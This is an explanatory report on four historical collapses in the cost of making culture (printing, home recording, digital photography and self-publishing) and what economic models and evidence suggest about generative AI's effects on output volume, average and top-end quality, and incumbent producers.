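# What Past Collapses in the Cost of Making Culture Can Tell Us About Generative AI

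## Four earlier cost collapses and the three patterns they are said to share

Generative AI is software that learns from a large collection of existing works and then produces new text, images or music on request. The kind that handles text is a large language model (LLM), such as those behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Generative AI can produce a short story, an illustration or a song with vocals in about a minute, for very little money. It is not yet clear how this will affect people who make books, music and pictures for a living, or people who enjoy them.

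A cost collapse is a large, fast fall in the cost of making a work or getting it to an audience. Four earlier ones come up repeatedly in discussions of generative AI: printing in fifteenth-century Europe, home recording, digital photography and self-publishing. From these, people draw three expectations about generative AI: the number of new works will surge, quality will drop, and established producers will survive anyway. Testing these expectations first requires some distinctions, because a book or a song has several costs, "quality" can refer to the average work or to the best ones, and established producers include people with opposed interests.

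### Five stages of cost

*How Digitization Has Created a Golden Age of Music, Movies, Books* (Waldfogel, 2017), an economist's survey of the media industries, describes how a pop album reached the shops before the internet. A record label signed a promising artist and paid for a recording, which required expensive equipment and skilled staff. It then made a video, secured radio play, and had the discs pressed and shipped in time for the few weeks when people might want them. The record companies' international trade body put the cost at about $1 million for a new artist. The trade body had a stake in that figure, but most musicians could not have afforded even a tenth of it.

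Making a cultural work and selling it involves five stages of cost. *Composing* is working out the words, the tune or the picture. *Fixing* is putting the work into a finished form that can be copied, such as a clean text, a master recording or a photographic negative. *Copying* multiplies it, *distributing* gets the copies to buyers, and *promoting* gets buyers to notice. Where the later stages cost more than a creator could pay, a publisher or record label acted as gatekeeper, and the creator needed its approval and money to reach an audience.

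UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural agency, also uses five stages in its 2009 framework for cultural statistics, but they run from creation through production, dissemination and exhibition to consumption. Its stages extend to the audience because UNESCO wants to count festival visits and reading as well as output. The framework groups fixing and copying under production, but a study of cost collapses needs to separate them, because printing made copying cheaper and home recording made fixing cheaper. The stages can still overlap, as when a photographer composes and fixes an image with the same press of the shutter.

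### The four technologies, and generative AI

Before printing, the hundredth copy of a book took as much labour as the first. According to *The impact of the printing press in Europe* (2024), a set of Boston University lecture slides, copying a Bible by hand took one man a year. Johannes Gutenberg set up his press in Mainz, Germany, around 1450. It used movable type, single metal letters that a worker arranged into a page, inked, pressed onto sheet after sheet, and then took apart to use again. Setting the page was slow, but the printer paid for it once and spread the cost over the whole edition. The book historian Lotte Hellinga, writing on the early trade in the Netherlands, gives 275 to 300 copies as a usual edition. By 1500 presses had opened in 205 European cities and the real price of books had fallen by two-thirds, according to Dittmar's *Information Technology and Economic Change*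 (2011). Printing made copying cheap, but distribution stayed expensive because books were heavy and damp ruined them. Dittmar cites sixteenth-century contracts in which a journey of some 360 kilometres added a fifth to the price. Printers often found it easier to reprint a popular text locally than to send for it.

Home recording means making records outside a professional studio. It relies on multitrack recording, a technique from the 1950s that gives each voice or instrument its own strip of tape, so that musicians can play their parts at different times and balance them afterwards. In September 1979 the Japanese firm TEAC released the first Portastudio, a four-track machine that used ordinary cassettes and let bands do this in a bedroom. Computers later replaced tape. According to Waldfogel (2022), in *Digitization and Its Consequences for Creative-Industry Product and Labor Markets*,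 Apple's GarageBand program, released in 2004, offers what a recording studio offers. These tools made fixing music in a recording cheap, though how cheap is disputed. The law scholars Pager and Priest describe a popular belief that a musician with a laptop can match a high-end studio, and think that people who use such beliefs to argue against copyright overstate their case. Musicians still had to get their records into shops until the 2000s, when Apple's iTunes store and then streaming removed that barrier. By Waldfogel's 2017 account, an artist could put a song on iTunes for about $10. People who cite home recording as a precedent today usually mean both cheaper recording and easier distribution.

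Film photographers paid for film, developing and prints for every picture. A digital camera records the image on an electronic sensor and saves it as a file, so once someone owns the camera, each new picture costs almost nothing, and they can see at once whether it worked. Digital cameras reached the wider public from the late 1990s, and camera phones followed in the 2000s. Recording an image became cheap, and so did copying it, since duplicating a file needs no darkroom, but a photographer still had to be in the right place and see the picture. Waldfogel reports that from about 2005 film-makers could also shoot footage fit for release on digital cameras that cost a few thousand dollars, roughly 1 percent of the price of the film cameras used before.

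Self-publishing is old, since authors have long been able to pay a printer and try to sell the copies themselves. The collapse in cost dates from 2007, when Amazon launched its Kindle e-book reader. As late as 2006, an author who hoped for commercial success needed an agent to persuade an editor at a major publishing house, and agents rejected most manuscripts. Through Kindle Direct Publishing, an author could upload a file and sell it in many countries without anyone's approval. Copying and distribution became nearly free, but promotion remained hard and a novel took as long to write as before.

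Generative AI makes that last part, the composing, cheaper. An LLM drafts the chapter. Image and music generators also fix the work, producing a picture or recording that is ready to copy. Copying and distributing were already cheap, and the software does not by itself bring an audience. People differ a good deal in how much of the composing they hand over, from typing a single line and posting whatever comes back to spending months rejecting and rewriting drafts. Still, a band with a Portastudio needed a song and a self-published novelist needed a novel, whereas a person with a generator can start without either.

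### Three claims that could be false

Popular versions of the forecast are either gloomy or hopeful. Conversable Economist's *Digitization of Media Industries* (2017), a blog post by the managing editor of the journal that published Waldfogel's survey, summarizes the gloomy one, in which good producers lose their income and fade while cheap, poor ones swamp the market. Scientific American's *The Slop Cycle*, by Deni Ellis Béchard, is more hopeful. In his account, each new medium sets off a rush of fast, imitative work, audiences adapt, and some lasting art emerges. Both versions include a surge of new work, much of it bad, but they differ on what happens to established producers. Neither is precise enough to test, so each expectation needs restating.

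The first claim is that a cost collapse causes an output flood, meaning that the number of new works released rises far above its earlier trend. Copies of existing works do not count, so a printer who ran off 300 copies of an old psalter added no new work. If releases were already growing by a tenth every year, another year of the same growth would not be a flood. The claim fails if the number of new works stayed on its earlier trend, or if it only appeared to jump because better record-keeping captured works that would once have gone unrecorded.

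The second claim is quality dilution, a fall in the average quality of new works, though not necessarily of the best ones. Suppose publishers release 1,000 novels a month, of which 100 are good. After costs collapse, they release 10,000, of which 300 are good. The share of good novels has dropped from 10 percent to 3 percent, so a reader who picks at random does much worse, but a reader who wants only the best hundred has three times as many good books to choose from. Economists measure how this second reader fares by kth-best quality, the quality of the work at a fixed rank, such as the 100th best released in a month. As long as the works that would have been released anyway still come out, adding more can't lower kth-best quality, because each new work either ranks below the 100th best or improves on it. It falls only if the added works stop good ones from being made. Finding the best hundred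 among 10,000 is a separate problem. The average can therefore fall while the top hundred improve, and the dilution claim fails only if the average holds steady or rises.

All of this assumes that someone can measure quality. Waldfogel accepts that no direct measure exists and instead uses ratings by critics and the public, along with what people buy or play. Critics' rankings can differ from sales rankings, and neither covers the thousands of works that nobody reviewed or bought.

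The third claim is incumbent resilience, meaning how far incumbents (anyone established before the cost fell) keep their sales, income or numbers afterwards. *The Democratisation Paradox* (2025), a post on a personal blog, gives a reassuring example. Professional photographers feared obsolescence when home cameras arrived and again when smartphones did, yet the profession "hasn't vanished". That is a very low bar for resilience, because a profession could lose nine-tenths of its members without vanishing.

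Incumbents can be split into three kinds. Rights-holding firms, such as publishers and record labels, own the works and live off their sale. Craft suppliers sell one of the stages as a service, such as scribes who copied books, studios that rented out rooms by the day and laboratories that developed film. Working creators are the writers, musicians, illustrators and photographers. A fall in cost affects each kind differently. If fixing becomes cheap, a label saves money on the service that a studio sells, so the label could prosper while the studio closes. The effect on creators is harder to assess, because the total that all authors earn can rise while the typical author earns less, if the number of authors grows faster than the money. The claim that incumbents survive is therefore three claims, and each needs its own measure and time period.

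### Why people reach for these comparisons

Precedents appeal partly because they give a sense of scale. Brookings' *Gutenberg's message to the AI era* (2024) opens by calling AI the biggest thing since movable type, then uses the history of printing to argue that governments should regulate what AI does rather than the technology itself. Precedents can also reassure. *Photography as historical analogy* (2026), from the newsletter nothing new under the sun, describes how people retell the arrival of photography as a fable in which those who overcome their fear of the new machine are rewarded. In *What history really tells us about AI's potential*, the market analyst Mulligan (2026) complains that both supporters and critics of AI cite the past, mostly inaccurately. He then offers his own examples of music and design software that won over traditionalists.

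The comparison with past collapses can affect lawsuits. In June 2025 the American federal judge Vince Chhabria ruled against a group of writers who had sued Meta for training AI on their books without permission. He nonetheless warned that such tools could "flood the market" and might greatly reduce sales of the typical human-written romance or spy novel. Under American copyright law, the effect on the market for a work helps decide whether someone may copy it without permission, so predictions of a flood could decide later cases. Two months later, Slater and Sinnreich (2025) replied with historical examples in *What History Can Teach Us About Copyright, AI, and 'Market Floods'*. They listed earlier alarms about the printing press, paperbacks, videotape and multitrack recorders, and argued that new media had tended to enlarge the market for old works as well as new ones. They added that many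 song catalogues have gained value in the streaming era, despite a flood of new music. Slater worked on Google's public policy team until 2022.

Their examples are real, but they don't quite answer the judge's point. Paperbacks made copying cheaper, and multitrack tape made it cheaper to fix mistakes, but he was worried about machines that compose. The drum machines that alarmed the American musicians' union come closest, since they did replace some players. Slater and Sinnreich's streaming evidence also concerns the catalogues of famous acts with proven hits, such as the Red Hot Chili Peppers, while Chhabria had the ordinary genre novelist in mind, so both sides could be right.

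In *AI is (not) the new*, the Google researchers Qadri, Prabhakaran and Denton (2026) set out to clear up this kind of muddle. They ask what someone means by calling AI a new printing press. The claim could be about the scale of dissemination, the loss of old authorities or the speed of change, and each would carry a different lesson. They want anyone who draws a comparison to name the property it rests on. They also distinguish consequences of the mechanism from those that depend on circumstances. A press necessarily produces identical copies, but printing split the Church only with the help of local princes and Bible translators. Their examples are library catalogues and encyclopedias, but the distinction applies just as well to markets in novels or songs. A surge in new works might follow fairly directly from cheap production, whereas what happens to a publisher or studio depends much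 more on contracts, copyright law and what buyers decide to pay for.

### What each case left behind

The four cases left very uneven records. For printing, the main source is the surviving books. Dittmar traces the spread of presses with the British Library's catalogue of books printed before 1501, which has 27,873 entries and is meant to cover nearly everything that survives. Its coverage is much weaker for pamphlets and other throwaway printing, which Dittmar believes made up a large, unmeasured share of output and which would account for most of any surge in cheap print. Prices come from buyers' notes and scattered archival papers, and Hellinga finds them hard to compare with the cost of living. Comparisons between printing and the manuscript era need extra care because the estimates behind Our World in Data's *Manuscript production per century, 6th to 15th century* count individual manuscripts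 before printing but titles or editions after it, and one edition might be 300 books. Nobody surveyed readers, and the evidence on quality is little more than complaints from contemporaries, many of whom had a stake in the old way of doing things.

Researchers studying recorded music can draw on sales charts, critics' lists, databases of releases and interviews with studio owners. These sources are much more detailed for the years since 2000 than for the cassette era. A demo that a band made on four tracks in 1983 and passed round to friends appears in none of them. Revenue in the later period is hard to interpret, however, because the file-sharing service Napster arrived in 1999 and made it easy to take music without paying. Waldfogel attributes most of the later fall in the industry's revenue to such copying, so anyone who uses revenue to judge how labels coped with cheap recording has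 to separate two shocks that came close together.

Self-publishing is recent enough that there are bestseller lists, counts of titles and many reader ratings to study. Goodreads, a site where readers review books, held 10 million reviews of 700,000 titles by 2014. Researchers can use a weekly list such as *USA Today*'s top 150 to check which successful books began as self-published ones. These lists are good evidence about the top of the market, but they provide no evidence about the average self-published book.

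Photography has no bestseller list, so the evidence is mostly official labour statistics on the number and earnings of people who call photography their job. These statistics help show how incumbents fared but barely measure quality. They can mislead even about jobs. Waldfogel's 2022 study points out that the US Economic Census counts activity inside firms, while cheap tools allow people to work outside them. Someone who sells wedding pictures at weekends, with no employer and no employees, can be missing from the figures.

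## Economic models: what cheaper production should do to output and quality

Because the records are so uneven, it helps to know what economists think a fall in cost should do. They start from a rule about entry, which means bringing a new product to market: people make a work when they expect its benefit to exceed its cost. *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026) applies this rule to books, counting as benefit both revenue and any other satisfaction an author gets from having written one. When the cost falls, more projects become worth doing, so more works appear.

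The rule explains why the number of new music releases in the United States tripled between 2000 and 2008 even though the recorded music industry's worldwide revenue fell by 70 percent after 1999. *Quality Predictability and the Welfare Benefits from New Products* (Aguiar and Waldfogel, 2018) attributes the growth to a fall in the cost of making, promoting and distributing music that was large enough to outweigh the lost revenue. Theory therefore gives fairly direct support for expecting a large increase in output. It doesn't predict the size of the increase, which depends on how many projects were just below the old threshold, or whether the extra works will be any good.

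### Whether anyone can spot a hit

Suppose a record costs $10,000 to make and release, and labels release every record they expect to earn more than that. The cost then drops to $3,000. If labels can forecast sales perfectly, the extra records all earn between $3,000 and $10,000. Some people will enjoy them, but none outsells the weakest record that would have come out anyway. But real forecasts are often wrong. A record expected to earn $5,000 may earn $200 or $2 million, so at the lower cost labels release some hits they would previously have turned down.

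The screenwriter William Goldman wrote of Hollywood that "nobody knows anything" about which films will succeed. Industry observers estimate that about one new film in ten succeeds commercially, with similar rates for books and music. If Goldman was literally right, studios might as well pick films at random, and the extra works that cheaper production allows would be as good on average as the old ones.

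These two extremes produce different benefits. With perfect foresight, the benefit is the conventional long tail, because adding works that everyone knows will sell modestly is like adding shelves to a shop. When success is unpredictable, the benefit is the random long tail, which Aguiar and Waldfogel also call the long tail in production. It is the gain from works that looked unpromising and sometimes turned out to be hits.

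Waldfogel uses shares of sales to compare perfect foresight with no foresight. Suppose the bestselling third of this year's songs takes 95 percent of the money. With perfect foresight, tripling releases adds the other two-thirds, which bring in the remaining 5 percent. With no foresight, the added two-thirds are a random selection and bring in about 67 percent, or 13 times as much. Real markets lie somewhere between. The multiple grows when people forecast badly. It also grows when a few hits dominate sales, because the 5 percent shrinks.

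### Recorded music

Aguiar and Waldfogel set out to measure where recorded music lies between these extremes. They first estimated how much people liked each song, using sales of individual digital tracks in 17 countries from the market-research firm Nielsen. Their model assumes that each person buys either one song or nothing each month, so they could estimate a song's appeal from its share of those choices. The model also has a parameter for how readily one song substitutes for another, since a song that merely takes listeners from a similar one adds little.

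They then forecast the appeal of songs released in the United States in 2011, using only what a record label could have known beforehand: the artist's past sales, the years since the artist's first record, the genre, the country of origin, and which of 13,507 labels had taken the song on. They fitted the forecasting formula to data from 2010 and applied it to the 2011 releases, so the forecasts did not use the 2011 songs' actual appeal. The formula explained about 32 percent of the variation in that appeal (an R² of 0.323).

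Finally, Aguiar and Waldfogel estimated how much buyers gained from the tripling of new songs. They removed two-thirds of the new 2011 songs, about 90,000, from a catalogue of more than two million tracks and calculated the loss in consumer surplus, the value buyers get beyond what they pay. Removing the songs that sold worst, as labels with perfect foresight would have done, reduced consumer surplus by $0.51 million. Removing the songs with the weakest forecasts reduced it by $10.09 million, because some of those had become hits. The gain from the random long tail was therefore 19.82 times the gain from the conventional one, which assumes perfect foresight. When they included producers' revenue and costs, the ratio was 11.57.

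The ratio of 20 compares two small amounts. Adding the songs from earlier years that cheap production made possible brings the gain to roughly $43 million for 2011, when Americans spent $7 billion on recorded music. The ratio also compares equal additions of new songs, so it doesn't mean that new works were worth 20 times as much as the internet's unlimited shelf space. Aguiar and Waldfogel estimate that limiting the whole 2011 catalogue, old songs included, to its 100,000 bestselling tracks would have cost buyers $86.4 million, about twice the gain from the new works.

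They also estimated how far costs must have fallen to triple the number of releases. By their estimate, a song had to earn about $1,800 in its first year to be worth releasing at the old cost and $19 at the new one, a fall by a factor of roughly 100. Nobody measured those costs directly. The estimates leave out later sales, concert income and the pleasure of making music, so the true costs were probably higher.

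The headline ratio rose between drafts of the study. Aguiar and Waldfogel (2015), a draft from May of that year, put it at more than fifteen. Aguiar and Waldfogel (2016), a later draft, put it at nearly twenty, as does the published article, although the article's abstract says only "substantially more". Some assumptions hardly affect the ratio. It would be 18.3 if releases doubled instead of tripling, and it stays between 19.78 and 19.88 however closely songs substitute for one another. Forecasting skill affects it much more. A formula fitted to the 2011 songs themselves, which explains 41 percent of the variation, lowers the ratio to 13.03, and an artificially improved forecast that explains 43 percent lowers it to 7.6.

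The argument therefore depends on whether record labels forecast better than a formula does. Labels hear the song, meet the band and watch the audience at a show. If that makes their forecasts even modestly better than the formula's, the gain shrinks by half or more. The formula captures some of their knowledge, because strong labels tend to sign promising artists. Aguiar and Waldfogel also point out that major labels passed over a growing share of the songs that became bestsellers, so labels misjudge many songs too. A ratio between 8 and 20 seems fair, and even 8 is large.

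### Films, television and books

In 2022 Waldfogel repeated the exercise for films, television and books, with rougher data. He had no full sales figures, so he counted how many users of the online database IMDb had rated each film or television title, and estimated book sales from weekly positions on *USA Today*'s top-150 list. He based his forecasts on factors such as genre, the record of the cast or author, the publisher and, for films, the budget. He also had to judge how many works would have come out if costs had not fallen.

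| Medium | Measure of success | Share of success predicted (R²) | Works that would have existed anyway | Random long tail as a multiple of the conventional one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music | Digital track sales | 0.32 | One-third of new songs | 19.82 |
| Films | Number of IMDb ratings | 0.57 | 250 a year | 3.83 |
| Television | Number of IMDb ratings | 0.11 | 100 series a year | 12.89 |
| Books | Approximate sales from bestseller ranks | 0.21 | 1,500 bestsellers | 8.62 |

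Films were the easiest to predict, even though the saying "nobody knows anything" comes from the film business. One likely reason is that studios put their largest budgets into sequels and other safe bets, so a film's budget is a good guide to how well it will do. Even so, the random long tail for films was nearly four times as large as the conventional one.

The ratio depends on more than predictability. Television and books were both harder to forecast than music, yet television had a smaller multiple than music, and books had the smallest. Part of the explanation is how widely buyers spread their money. In 2000, books outside the 100,000 bestselling titles took about 40 percent of sales, whereas in the 2011 music data the equivalent tracks took under 5 percent. The conventional long tail is therefore larger for books to begin with, which makes the random long tail a smaller multiple of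 it.

The result for books is the least reliable of the four. Waldfogel could see only titles that had reached the top 150 in at least one week, so he was testing whether anyone could tell a big bestseller from a small one. An editor choosing among manuscripts faces a different problem. The figure of 1,500 is also an assumption. If it is right, works that exist because of digital technology account for about 10 percent of bestseller sales. He estimated about 10 percent for films and about half for television.

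### More works with a lower average

So far, cheaper production has meant more works of the same kind, which Aguiar and Waldfogel compare to taking more draws from an urn of possible products. Reimers and Waldfogel argue that LLMs may also change what is in the urn. LLMs might help talented writers produce better books, or more books of the same standard, and might let people who could not otherwise write a book produce a passable one. The effect on readers then depends on both the number of works and how their quality changes.

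Suppose that 1,000 works come out each month before the cost of production falls, and that their quality follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. After the cost falls, 3,000 works come out each month, and their quality has the same spread but a mean of −0.5.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Works released | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Average quality | 0 | −0.5 |
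| 10th best | 2.33 | 2.21 |
| 100th best | 1.28 | 1.33 |
| 500th best | 0 | 0.47 |
| log(1 + sum of e^quality) | 7.41 | 8.01 |

The 10th best of 1,000 works is 1 percent from the top of the curve, or 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. The 10th best of 3,000 is a third of 1 percent from the top, or 2.71 standard deviations above the mean. Subtracting 0.5 leaves 2.21. The same method gives the other ranks.

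Average quality falls (quality dilution), and the top-ranked works are slightly worse. Below about 60th place, the work at each rank is better than before. Because a bell curve thins out quickly at its edges, a small drop in the mean removes a large share of the exceptional works. The number with quality above 2.33 drops from ten to about seven, while the number above zero rises from 500 to about 926. Someone who reads only the ten best books a month loses a little, while someone who reads hundreds gains. Reimers and Waldfogel's data on Amazon e-books show lower average quality and gains below the top 100.

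The kth-best quality can fall only if some works that would have come out anyway disappear or get worse. It falls in the example because the whole distribution shifts, which means that some strong works were lost or became worse, perhaps because good writers gave up or hurried. If instead the original 1,000 works survive unchanged and the other 2,000 have a mean of −0.75, the overall average is still −0.5, but the 10th best rises to about 2.39. The effect on the best books therefore depends on what happens to the people who would have written them, which a count of new releases doesn't measure.

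The last row of the table measures the value of the whole list using the logit model, a standard economic model in which each reader picks a favourite from everything available. Consumer surplus per person is proportional to log(1 + sum of e^quality), where e is about 2.718 and the 1 stands for the option of buying nothing. In the example, e^quality averages about 1.65 before and 1 after, so the sum goes from roughly 1,649 to 3,000 and the surplus rises by 8 percent. Mean quality would have to fall by ln 3, or about 1.10, to cancel the tripling in the number of works, because each work's e^quality would then be a third as large.

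This formula tends to overvalue weak work. Suppose the original 1,000 works are unchanged and the quality of the other 2,000 averages −1, with a standard deviation of 0.3, so that only about one of them beats the old median. The best 500 works hardly change, yet the log term rises from 7.41 to 7.79. This is because the logit model assumes that every reader has a private taste for every work, so any work might be somebody's favourite, and that every reader considers all 3,000. For their main estimates, both pairs of economists use nested logit, in which works can be closer substitutes and an extra one adds less value. In the music study, the gain from the extra songs is about $13 million if substitutability is assumed to be at the low end of the plausible range, and $5 million if it is at the high end.

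Cheaper production can help readers and still hurt established sellers. In the main example, nearly everyone buys something both before and after costs fall, so total sales hardly change and the average work sells a third as many copies. The hundred bestselling works' share of sales drops from about 39 percent to 20 percent.

### Search, congestion and crowding out

Nobody considers 3,000 books a month, and finding a good one takes time. Aguiar and Waldfogel's 2016 draft leaves the effort of discovery out of its calculations. They defend this by arguing that discovery may have become easier. A radio station trying out a new song takes up the time of thousands of listeners, many of whom won't like it, whereas an online service can try the song on a few people who enjoy similar music. They add that new artists and independent labels make up a growing share of the bestsellers. That is good evidence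 that listeners found some of the good songs, but it can't show how many they missed, because sales data don't distinguish a song nobody found from one nobody liked.

*Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) builds its model around search on a stock-image site, where businesses and journalists license ready-made pictures at a single price that the site sets. Each artist decides whether to offer one image, and whether to make it with AI. Buyers decide whether to visit, weighing the effort of searching against the quality they expect and the size of the selection, which they value for its own sake. A buyer who visits sees one image at random and buys it if it suits them.

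In Goldberg and Lam's simulation, adding AI images to a site can raise or lower its sales, depending on how well the images suit buyers. The simulation has 4,500 possible buyers and 5,000 possible artists, and a buyer who lands on a human-made image buys it 25 percent of the time. When 2,000 artists offer human-made images, about 65 percent of buyers visit and the site makes about 731 sales. Adding 1,000 AI images that suit a buyer only 12.5 percent of the time raises the share of buyers who visit to 81 percent. Sales rise to about 758, even though each visit is less likely to end in a purchase. If the AI images suit a buyer only 6.25 percent of the time, sales fall to about 664, although the site still has more visitors than it did without them. If buyers cared less about the size of the selection, the number of visitors would fall too.

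The human artists lose in both cases. There are now 50% more images competing for each visitor's attention, and expected sales per human-made image drop from 0.37 to about 0.30. This is congestion, in which each newcomer lowers everyone else's chance of being found and has no reason to take that into account. Sellers can't cut their prices in response, because the site sets them. Artists who can no longer cover their costs leave, an effect called crowding out.

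Goldberg and Lam sort the possible outcomes by how much cheaper AI images are to make and how much more or less buyers like them. If AI images are worse on average, the market can grow or shrink, as in the example. If they are better and much cheaper, the market grows but each image sells less often. Goldberg and Lam's data place the real site in this group. If AI images are much better and only somewhat cheaper, the artists who remain sell more often, but such markets are also very likely to lose all their human artists.

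The model's results depend heavily on some of its assumptions. It assumes that buyers search at random, which probably exaggerates congestion, since a decent search engine would steer them away from pictures they don't want. Goldberg and Lam accept that a site's matching tools can shift the threshold between growth and contraction. On the other hand, the model lets each artist make only one image, which excludes people who upload thousands. It also assumes that the artists with the lowest costs of working by hand have the highest costs of using AI, so it can't represent skilled photographers who gain the most from AI, although Reimers and Waldfogel think talented writers might gain in that way.

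### Superstars

The logit example does little to explain why audiences also concentrate on a few performers. In *The Economics of Superstars* (1981), the economist Sherwin Rosen attributes this to two conditions. First, lesser talent is a poor substitute for greater talent, so several mediocre concerts don't add up to a superb one. Second, technologies such as records and broadcasts let one performer serve a huge audience at little extra cost. When both conditions hold, a performer who is only slightly better than the next can take much of the market and earn far more.

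Cheaper copying and distribution strengthen this effect by letting the best performers reach more people, but cheaper composing doesn't, at least directly. A music generator gives a star no larger audience than streaming already did, but it does add rivals. If listeners can tell who is best and want only the best, the rivals take little from the top performers and mostly hurt the musicians below them. That is almost the reverse of the logit example, where the hundred bestselling works lost half their share. The two theories predict different losers because they make different assumptions about how much people value variety for its own sake.

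Superstar incomes also affect whether people make a work at all, because the expected benefit includes a small chance of a very large income. Suppose one novel in 10,000 earns $1 million and the rest earn nothing. The average is $100, so someone interested only in money would not write a novel that costs them $1,000 of their time, but would release one that costs $20, and then another. If there is room for only a limited number of hits, each new novel mostly lowers the odds for the others. It also gives readers more to sort through, even if it cost its author very little.

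## Printing: evidence from surviving books, prices and contemporary complaints

Fifteenth-century printers followed the economists' rule about entry, taking on a text when they expected its sales to cover paper, type and wages. The press made copying cheaper but did not make writing any faster, so existing texts were the easiest to choose, and most early printers chose old ones. Printing is therefore good evidence about a flood of copies, but less so about a flood of new works.

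### How many copies

The best-known estimates come from the economic historians Buringh and Van Zanden (2009), whose *Charting the "Rise of the West"* covers western Europe from the sixth century to the eighteenth. For printed books, they counted titles in library catalogues and in national lists of every traceable edition, then multiplied by an assumed number of copies per edition. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in book production* gives the assumptions as 100 copies in the 1450s, 500 by 1500 and 1,000 by 1800. For manuscripts, Buringh and Van Zanden started from a sample of survivors and corrected it for the places and periods that it covers badly. Vikidia's *European Output of Printed Books ca. 1450–1800* reproduces their totals in a chart with its data attached.

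| Century | Manuscripts | Printed books |
|---|---|---|
| 13th | 1.8 million | – |
| 14th | 2.7 million | – |
| 15th | 5.0 million | 12.6 million |
| 16th | – | 217 million |
| 17th | – | 532 million |
| 18th | – | 984 million |

The fifteenth-century row compares a hundred years of copying by hand with fewer than fifty years of printing. Per year, presses made more than five times as many books as scribes did. Manuscript output had itself nearly doubled since the previous century, and had it kept growing at that rate, sixteenth-century Europe would have produced about 9 million books. It produced about 24 times that number, so even if the estimates were off several-fold, the increase would still be very large.

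AI Impacts fitted separate trends to the years before and after 1500, and found that the time book output took to double fell from 104 years to 43. The 43-year figure averages over uneven growth. Total output, including manuscripts, rose about twelvefold from the fifteenth century to the sixteenth. Over the next two centuries it doubled only about every 90 years, not much faster than before Gutenberg. So printing seems to have raised output to a far higher level, after which growth returned to roughly its medieval pace. The data points are 50 or 100 years apart, so they can't show how sudden the rise was.

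Other estimates of the number of books printed in the fifteenth century are higher. *The survival chance of books*, on the Dutch book history site Bibliopolis, gives 17 million copies, and Second Renaissance's *How the Printing Press Spread Across Europe* (2025) repeats a popular figure of 20 million. Scholars broadly agree that 28,000 to 29,000 editions from before 1501 are known, so the disagreement is mostly about print runs. Seventeen million copies implies about 600 per edition and 20 million about 700, whereas Buringh and Van Zanden never assume more than 500 for those years.

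Direct evidence on print runs is thin. Research Fragments' *Graphing Neddermeyer* (2013), a blog post, plots the print-run figures that the German historian Uwe Neddermeyer published in 1998, which range from solid historical records to scholars' guesses. He had figures for 86 editions from before 1480, and 36 of them came from one firm, Sweynheym and Pannartz of Subiaco and Rome, which nearly always printed 275 copies. Without that firm, most runs fall below 250, with a smaller group between 750 and 1,000, so few editions were close to the average size. The sample also leans towards books that survived well. The editions that Neddermeyer could match to surviving copies had 40 each on average, against 14.4 for all books printed before 1501 (incunabula).

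For the sixteenth century, the true totals were probably higher than Buringh and Van Zanden's estimates, which are deliberately low. *Book Printing in Europe*, by Leu, a historian at Zurich's central library, puts the average edition at over 1,000 copies around 1500 and about 1,300 later in the century. Buringh and Van Zanden assume roughly half that and leave out editions of which no copy survives.

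### Old texts and new ones

In these counts, each edition is a separate title. Our World in Data's *Production of printed books per half century* (2026) quotes a rule under which a new edition of the Bible counts as another title, so the number of titles can rise even if no one writes a new work.

Much of the early rise in editions came from reprints of older texts. Leu finds that 38 authors or texts went through more than a hundred printings each, and together they make up nearly 8,000 of some 27,000 incunabula. Church service books, Latin grammars, Cicero, Virgil and Thomas Aquinas sold reliably, and with no real copyright any printer could reissue them. Most of these authors had died before the press was invented. The number of editions could grow quickly, as it did in Venice. In *The war against printing*, an essay for Engelsberg Ideas, the historian Alexander Lee reports 176 editions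 there in the first five years after a press opened in 1469, and more than 4,000 by 1500.

By contrast, Leu's list of the most-read writers of the sixteenth century starts with Martin Luther, Philipp Melanchthon, the Bible and Erasmus, and includes no medieval author. New writing did reach the presses in quantity, but only two generations after printing began, and it took humanist scholarship and a religious revolt to produce it. Printing also helped the revolt. Dittmar and the data scientist Skipper Seabold, writing in LSE Business Review, found that Protestant ideas spread most in cities where several printers were already competing when Luther published his theses in 1517.

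It is hard to tell whether this counts as an output flood because the earlier trend is missing. *Book production in Europe 1450 - 1800* (Buringh, 2018) contains the yearly counts of titles behind such estimates. These counts begin in 1454, so they don't show how many new treatises, poems or sermons people wrote each year before that. The sixteenth century probably saw a flood of new works, but the evidence for it is only what printers sold.

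### The books that disappeared

The catalogues are also missing editions that left no surviving copy, and statisticians can estimate how many with a method from ecology. A naturalist who sees many butterfly species only once has probably missed many others. Likewise, if many editions survive in only one copy, many others have probably disappeared. Green, McIntyre and Needham studied 28,767 fifteenth-century editions, of which 2,039 survive in three copies, 3,217 in two and 7,488 in one. The counts rise steeply as the number of copies falls, and extending that trend to zero copies gives an estimate of about 20,000 lost editions.

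Green and McIntyre later refined the estimate in *Lost Books* (edited by Bruni and Pettegree, 2016). They fitted a statistical curve that allows for copies being lost together, as when a library burns down, and estimated that about 42,500 editions were printed, of which nearly a third are missing.

| Format | Known editions | Estimated editions printed | Estimated share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folio (large) | 7,927 | 9,360 | 15% |
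| Quarto | 13,312 | 18,666 | 29% |
| Octavo (small) | 5,092 | 8,530 | 40% |
| Broadside (single sheet) | 2,356 | 5,950 | 60% |

The total depends on how they group the books. When they fitted a separate curve to each format, the estimated loss rose to 62 percent, even without the broadsides. Bibliopolis, by contrast, says that at most 5 percent of editions have been lost. Researchers can match 90 to 95 percent of the titles in fifteenth-century German booksellers' advertisements to a surviving book, which gives some support to a low figure. But about half the editions that the Ripoli press in Florence printed have vanished, according to its account book for 1476 to 1484. The press did a lot of cheap single-sheet work, while booksellers were more likely to advertise books, so both results can be true.

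Some large print runs have almost or completely disappeared. Between 1498 and 1500 the monastery of Montserrat in Catalonia ordered more than 200,000 indulgences, printed certificates that promised relief from punishment for sin, and only six survive. A bishop in Sicily ordered 130,000 in 1500, and none survive. A later English alphabet book had a print run of 10,000, and no copies remain. Readers wore such things out. Pettegree, who directs a catalogue of early European printing, argues that the best-preserved books may be the ones people used least, because big Latin volumes went straight onto library shelves.

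Besides indulgences, which add nothing to the number of new works, the catalogues miss new ballads, almanacs and news pamphlets. Any flood of new writing was therefore larger than the surviving editions suggest, though no one can say by how much.

### Prices

Dittmar and Seabold collected prices for manuscripts and printed books and found that the raw price of a book fell by 2.4 percent a year for more than a century after Gutenberg. At that rate, a price falls by about 70 percent in fifty years and 91 percent in a hundred. Dittmar had earlier estimated a similar fall, of two-thirds, by 1500.

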